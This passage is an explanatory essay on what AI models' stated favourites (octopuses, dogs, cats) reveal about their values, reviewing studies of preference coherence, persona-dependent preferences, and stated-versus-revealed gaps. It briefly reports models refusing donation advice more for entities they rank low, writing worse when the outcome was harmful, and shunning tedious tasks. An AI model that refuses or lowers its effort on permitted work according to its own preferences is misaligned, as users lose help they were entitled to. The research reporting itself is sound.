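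Asking the model directly is less reliable. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked about bundles of items that those preferences left unranked. In one check, the two models tested almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. In *Mind the Gap*, models readily chose "Depends", but that task asked for the model's own priorities and had no correct answer. Together, the results suggest that the number of "can't decide" replies depends heavily on how the surveyor asks.

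Favourites are harder to test this way. Ajayi and colleagues left out books, films and games because spending more time on them brings diminishing returns. They also left out popular culture and sports because these had no quality that they could strengthen or weaken, which is arguably true of an octopus too. A surveyor could offer an hour at the octopus tank or an hour with the dolphins, then add ten minutes to one of them, but this would measure which visit the model would choose rather than which animal it likes best.

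## What a stable answer says about a model's values

Suppose a surveyor uses fair wordings, tries each option in every position, starts every run in a new chat, and checks the parser against the raw replies. If one model still answers "octopus" nearly every time, the surveyor can safely report that it does. Reporting that the model values octopuses, or even likes them, adds a claim about why it gives that answer, and other causes could produce the same replies.

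### Four explanations for one answer

The simplest explanation is that the model repeats whatever people wrote most often in its training text. This doesn't explain a preference for octopuses well. In *AI loves octopuses*, Harrington points out that they almost never appear on people's lists of favourite animals, so a model that copied the most common human answer would probably say "dog" or "cat". The explanation might still hold in a narrower form if octopuses are popular in text that resembles a chat with an AI, such as stories about clever machines. Checking this would require searching the training text, which most developers keep private.

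Another possibility is that later training narrowed the range of things the model says. A commenter argued this about the favourite-colour survey described earlier. The models could choose from 16.7 million colour codes but kept returning a few shades, with hardly any pink or red and no white. The commenter compared this to asking a chatbot for a random surname or a coin flip, which also tends to produce the same few results. The surveyor replied that the question had asked for a favourite, not a random colour, and that people also favour blue, purple and green. Asking the same models for a random colour would help to settle this, but the surveyor hadn't tried it. Parikh's models nearly always named the oak when asked for a tree, but few people would take that as evidence that AI has a strong preference for oaks.

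The answer may also belong to a character the chatbot is playing. A chatbot writes as a helpful assistant by default, and "octopus" may be what such an assistant would say. After Kimi K2 Thinking named mantis shrimps and otters, a commenter on Harrington's post suggested that an intelligent person might show off fun facts about these animals.

Finally, the model may have a disposition that also guides what it does, such as which task it picks or how hard it works. This is probably what most readers imagine when they see a headline about what AI loves. This explanation is compatible with the others, since a character can have steady dispositions and may have come from the training text.

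### How far a stable answer moves the odds

An answer supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

new odds = old odds × P(answers if explanation 1 is true) / P(answers if explanation 2 is true)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the octopus answers come from a disposition that guides action rather than from a narrowed range of outputs. A stable favourite might have a probability of 90% under the first explanation and 85% under the second. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, so seeing a stable favourite would raise the reader's confidence in the disposition only from 20% to about 21%. If both probabilities were 90%, the reader's confidence would stay at 20%.

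More runs do little to distinguish the two explanations, because once both imply that this model answers "octopus", both also predict that answer on the next run. The ratio of 1.06 applies to the whole pattern of answers, so it would be a mistake to multiply by 1.06 for each of 100 runs and get a ratio of about 340.

A different kind of test can give much stronger evidence. The surveyor could have the model choose between writing a paragraph about octopuses and one about dogs, offering the options in both orders and without mentioning favourites, and then have it write the paragraph. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model would usually pick the octopus if it has the disposition, and a 20% chance if it only has a narrow range of outputs. If it usually picks the octopus, the reader's confidence that it has the disposition rises from 21% to 48%. If it doesn't, that confidence falls to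 9%. These probabilities are invented, and other readers might choose different ones, but a result that is about equally likely under both explanations should barely change anyone's confidence.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the training text | The answer changes with the language, in line with what speakers of that language write |
| Narrowed range of outputs | "Name a random animal" also gets "octopus" |
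| A character | The answer changes when the prompt assigns a different character |
| A disposition that guides action | The model picks octopus tasks when nobody has mentioned favourites |

### Do friendly models like friendly dogs?

Harrington's explanation for the popularity of dogs is that developers train models to be friendly and obedient, and this training may carry over into a liking for animals with the same traits, which dogs show more than cats. In his data, dogs received 29.4% of answers on the median question and cats 0.6%, a much wider gap than in polls of people.

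He also gives the best evidence against this suggestion, the seven-to-five split in favour of cats among models asked for a favourite animal. If training gave each model an 80% chance of leaning towards dogs, the chance of exactly five out of 12 doing so would be 0.3%. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, the chance would be 19%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 58 to 1 against the suggestion.

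The real ratio is much smaller. Without the three models that favoured cats by a single reply, dogs lead by five models to four, which lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1. The 12 models also aren't independent tests, and the count doesn't reflect how strongly some of them favoured dogs. Harrington suggests that if the split isn't noise, his other questions may have been biased towards dogs. The phrase "most likeable animal", for example, comes close to describing a dog.

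One commenter on his post expected Kimi K2 to favour dogs less because its developer had trained it with checkable tasks and self-criticism instead of human ratings. In a rough test of this idea, the model did name cats slightly more often than dogs when asked the bare question. Another suggestion was that cats are more popular in China, where Kimi was developed. But DeepSeek's models are also Chinese, and of the two in Harrington's survey, one named cats only once and the other three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he remembered as the model that favoured cats most, named them in 36 of 113 replies, although its American developer also trains for friendliness.

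Octopuses are harder for the theory to explain, because they are neither obedient nor sociable. Harrington proposes that models choose animals that resemble their own character, and when he asked several models which traits were involved, they listed intelligence, curiosity, playfulness and creativity. But cats are also curious and playful. A theory that can explain a preference for dogs, octopuses or cats equally well gets little support from any of those preferences. The models' stated reasons are also weak evidence, because Schwitzgebel found that models misdescribe how they would have answered.

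A better test would compare one model before and after it was trained to be friendly, as Parikh did to trace the word "serendipity". If the preference for dogs over cats appeared only after that training, Harrington's suggestion would look much stronger.

### Coherent choices

*Utility Engineering* makes the best-known case that models have real preferences. It had 23 models choose between outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In each prompt, the model had to choose which of two states of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

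The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted them to the choices:

P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If x scores 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. One set of scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

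Larger models also contradicted themselves less, producing fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

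Answers that fit together across many questions are much stronger evidence of a model's values than a list of favourites, because separate habits for separate questions would be unlikely to fit together so well. But a model that always wrote as the same character would also give coherent answers, so coherence doesn't settle whether the values are the model's own. *Utility Engineering* suggests that models' utilities become more alike because the models learned from overlapping text.

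A model can also produce coherent rankings just by following instructions. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five leading models rank the same names by merit and by alphabetical order (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). Rankings from paired choices and from a single list had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 for merit and at least 0.999 for alphabetical order. The models were more coherent about alphabetical order even though it has nothing to do with what they value, so coherence alone does not show that a ranking reflects a model's values.

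### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues included the alphabet only as a check. They mainly wanted to know whether a model's preferences predict what it does in separate conversations where nobody mentions those preferences. They used 72 entities that could receive donations, without revealing what kind of entity they were, and compared each model's ranking of them with its behaviour.

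| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising a user where to donate a $1,000 lottery win | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for lower-ranked entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Higher accuracy for preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
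| Completing multi-step tasks with tools | No significant difference in any model |

The models' donation advice correlated almost perfectly with their preference ranking, and their refusals followed the ranking too, although nobody had told them to act on it. But the prompt that measured preferences asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". A model that judges one charity more useful than another will naturally recommend it to a user with money to give. The correlation therefore shows that the judgement holds across two situations, not that the model wants the charity to succeed.

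The reading test comes closer to measuring what a model wants. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. For one model, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but this was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values and not on the size of the differences. In the model with the opposite pattern, the relationship did not meet the study's threshold on the main set of 9,427 questions but did on a second set of 3,270.

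The tool tasks used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, which gave 400 runs per group on the 16 security puzzles. Even if the runs were independent, a difference would need to be roughly five to seven points to stand out from chance, so an effect as small as the one on reading questions would have gone unnoticed. Slama and colleagues acknowledge this, and think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals.

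### Trying harder for a preferred outcome

People usually try harder for things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models do the same. The researchers had seven models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Based on the scores described earlier, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking for half of the texts and from the bottom third for the other half.

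Three AI judges compared the texts in each pair without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for more effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
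| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing. This was true in each of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of them. Even the chance to save 1,000 human lives didn't lead to better texts than a competition with no stated outcome.

One objection is that developers already train chatbots to do their best for everyone, so an incentive couldn't make them try harder. The plea for effort shows that their effort could still increase. This only partly answers the objection, because a plea is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. A model could respond to instructions and still have preferences that don't affect its effort.

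The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. But the harmful outcomes were just as fictional, and they still made the writing worse. This suggests that the models took account of what the competition would fund. They may even have a kind of motive, an aversion to helping with harm that they acquired in training. The study didn't include people or the newest and most capable models, so it can't show how much an equally hypothetical prize would improve human writing, or whether stronger models would respond differently.

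### Choosing the work and then doing it

A preference could affect which task a model chooses without affecting how well the model does it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 or 40 words. The models were more likely to pick the short version when the job was tedious, like sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative jobs would take the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

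In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The most and least popular types of question were usually more than 600 Elo points apart. A gap of 600 means a model would choose the more popular type about 97% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite type was "leisure". The researchers created these questions by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a model write questions that would lead to similar texts.

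The leisure result is weaker evidence against a narrowed range of outputs than it looks. When the models could write freely, a labelling model classed 84% of their 400 essays as "contemplative". A model that habitually writes contemplative essays would probably also pick the question that leads to one. Also, AI wrote these questions while people wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

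The aversion to tedium is harder to explain as a habit of output, since training rewards chatbots for doing ordinary tasks like sorting words. It could still come from human text, which contains many complaints about boring work. Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before their later training, so they couldn't tell when the aversion appeared.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models how motivated they are to do a task and compares their reports with their effort, performance and choices between tasks. The reports align with the choices, but a model that reports high motivation may be predicting that it will do the task well, which is different from wanting to do it.

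### Whose preference is it?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such choices inside two open models. They had each model choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, turned the choices into scores, and searched the model's internal activity for a direction that predicted the scores. On new tasks, the predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

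The direction also affected Gemma's choices. When the researchers strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the change lowered that chance to about 1%, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect. This is good evidence that the model represents some options as better than others and uses that representation when it chooses.

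Gemma's preferences depended on the character it was playing. When the prompt told it to be evil, its scores correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's, and harmful tasks now scored higher than harmless ones along the same internal direction. Even a simple instruction like "you adore cheese" shifted its choices, and the direction tracked the shift closely. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

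So a model's preferences can belong to a character and still guide its actions. This evidence supports a claim about the default assistant, not about the model under every prompt. A favourite given with no system prompt may therefore not describe the same model inside a company's app, where the developer has told it to play a different character.

### Principles, cases and longer answers

A disposition should also hold when the same issue comes up in another form. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested this by comparing models' stated and revealed preferences. They wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each ten times, and paired them with concrete cases. For instance, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two people.

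Gu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's probability of following a principle in general and in specific cases. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model backs a principle 90% of the time in general, a gap of 0.37 could mean it follows that principle in only 53% of specific cases. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it did choose in the specific cases.

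These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. Killing two people to save five is a different choice from killing one to save five, so a model can change its answer without contradicting itself. One of the general questions is whether people put looks before money in a partner, which tests the model's beliefs about people rather than its own preferences. The measure also can't fall below zero, so random variation alone raises the average.

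In a more telling case, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate, although the income and looks described were the same both times. When asked why, it talked about compatibility and never mentioned gender. But Wang and colleagues object that none of these cases reveals a preference in the usual sense, because the model only describes a choice and the choice has no consequences.

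Longer answers can also change which values a model appears to prefer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used 1,360 everyday dilemmas to rank 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, in five small model families. In the short version, the model picked one of two actions, and each choice counted in favour of the values behind that action. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values it preferred most, and a value ranked higher the earlier it appeared.

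The short and long rankings were only weakly correlated, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved the match only modestly. Part of the mismatch may come from measuring the two rankings differently, since a writer may put the most persuasive argument first instead of the most important. But rankings based on 5 arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20, even though the method was the same. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a leading chatbot might be more consistent.

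### Three claims of rising strength

Headlines tend to treat a reply, a disposition and a value as the same thing, but each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A regularity in replies | The same answer across runs, wordings and orders, for named models | "This model usually says 'octopus' when asked for its favourite animal" |
| A disposition that holds across situations | The answer predicts choices in other formats and tasks, where nobody asks for a favourite | "This model tends to favour octopuses when it has to choose" |
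| A value that motivates | The model works harder or gives something up for it without instructions, in a test where other cues do change its behaviour | "This model wants octopuses to do well" |

A well-run favourites survey can establish the regularity but not the disposition, however many runs it includes, because every run asks the same sort of question. The studies above show that some dispositions do exist. All five of the Institute's models recommended the entities they rated highly, and all 20 of Wang's avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. But the response-length study found much weaker links, and *Mind the Gap* reported mixed results, so a surveyor has to test each preference instead of assuming that it carries over to other behaviour.

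The evidence for a value that motivates the model is weaker. Preferred outcomes didn't improve the writing, and their effect on reading accuracy was tiny and inconsistent. Wang's models had to perform the tasks they chose, but they gave up nothing to get them. A stronger test would require extra work for the preferred task. If a model reliably accepted 40 tedious conversions to write about octopuses, when it could have written about dogs after only 20, its preference for octopuses would be hard to dismiss as a habit of speech.

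A surveyor can test for a disposition with little effort by using the choice between two paragraphs described above. Other tests could ask the model to pick an animal for a child's story or advise a user which of two aquarium exhibits to visit. The surveyor should write down the expected result first and include a request for a random animal as a comparison. If the model favours octopuses in the story and exhibit tests but not when asked for a random animal, the narrowed-output explanation becomes less likely. Ruling out the character explanation would require repeating the tests with other characters.

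The button polls need even more caution, because the model only describes what it would do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the preferences that models express in standard questionnaires with those implied by their moves in strategic games. The questionnaires suggested more concern for the partner's payoff than the games did. Pressing blue puts other people's survival ahead of one's own safety, so a model that always says "blue" might still play red in a game with points at stake, and someone would have to run the game to find out.
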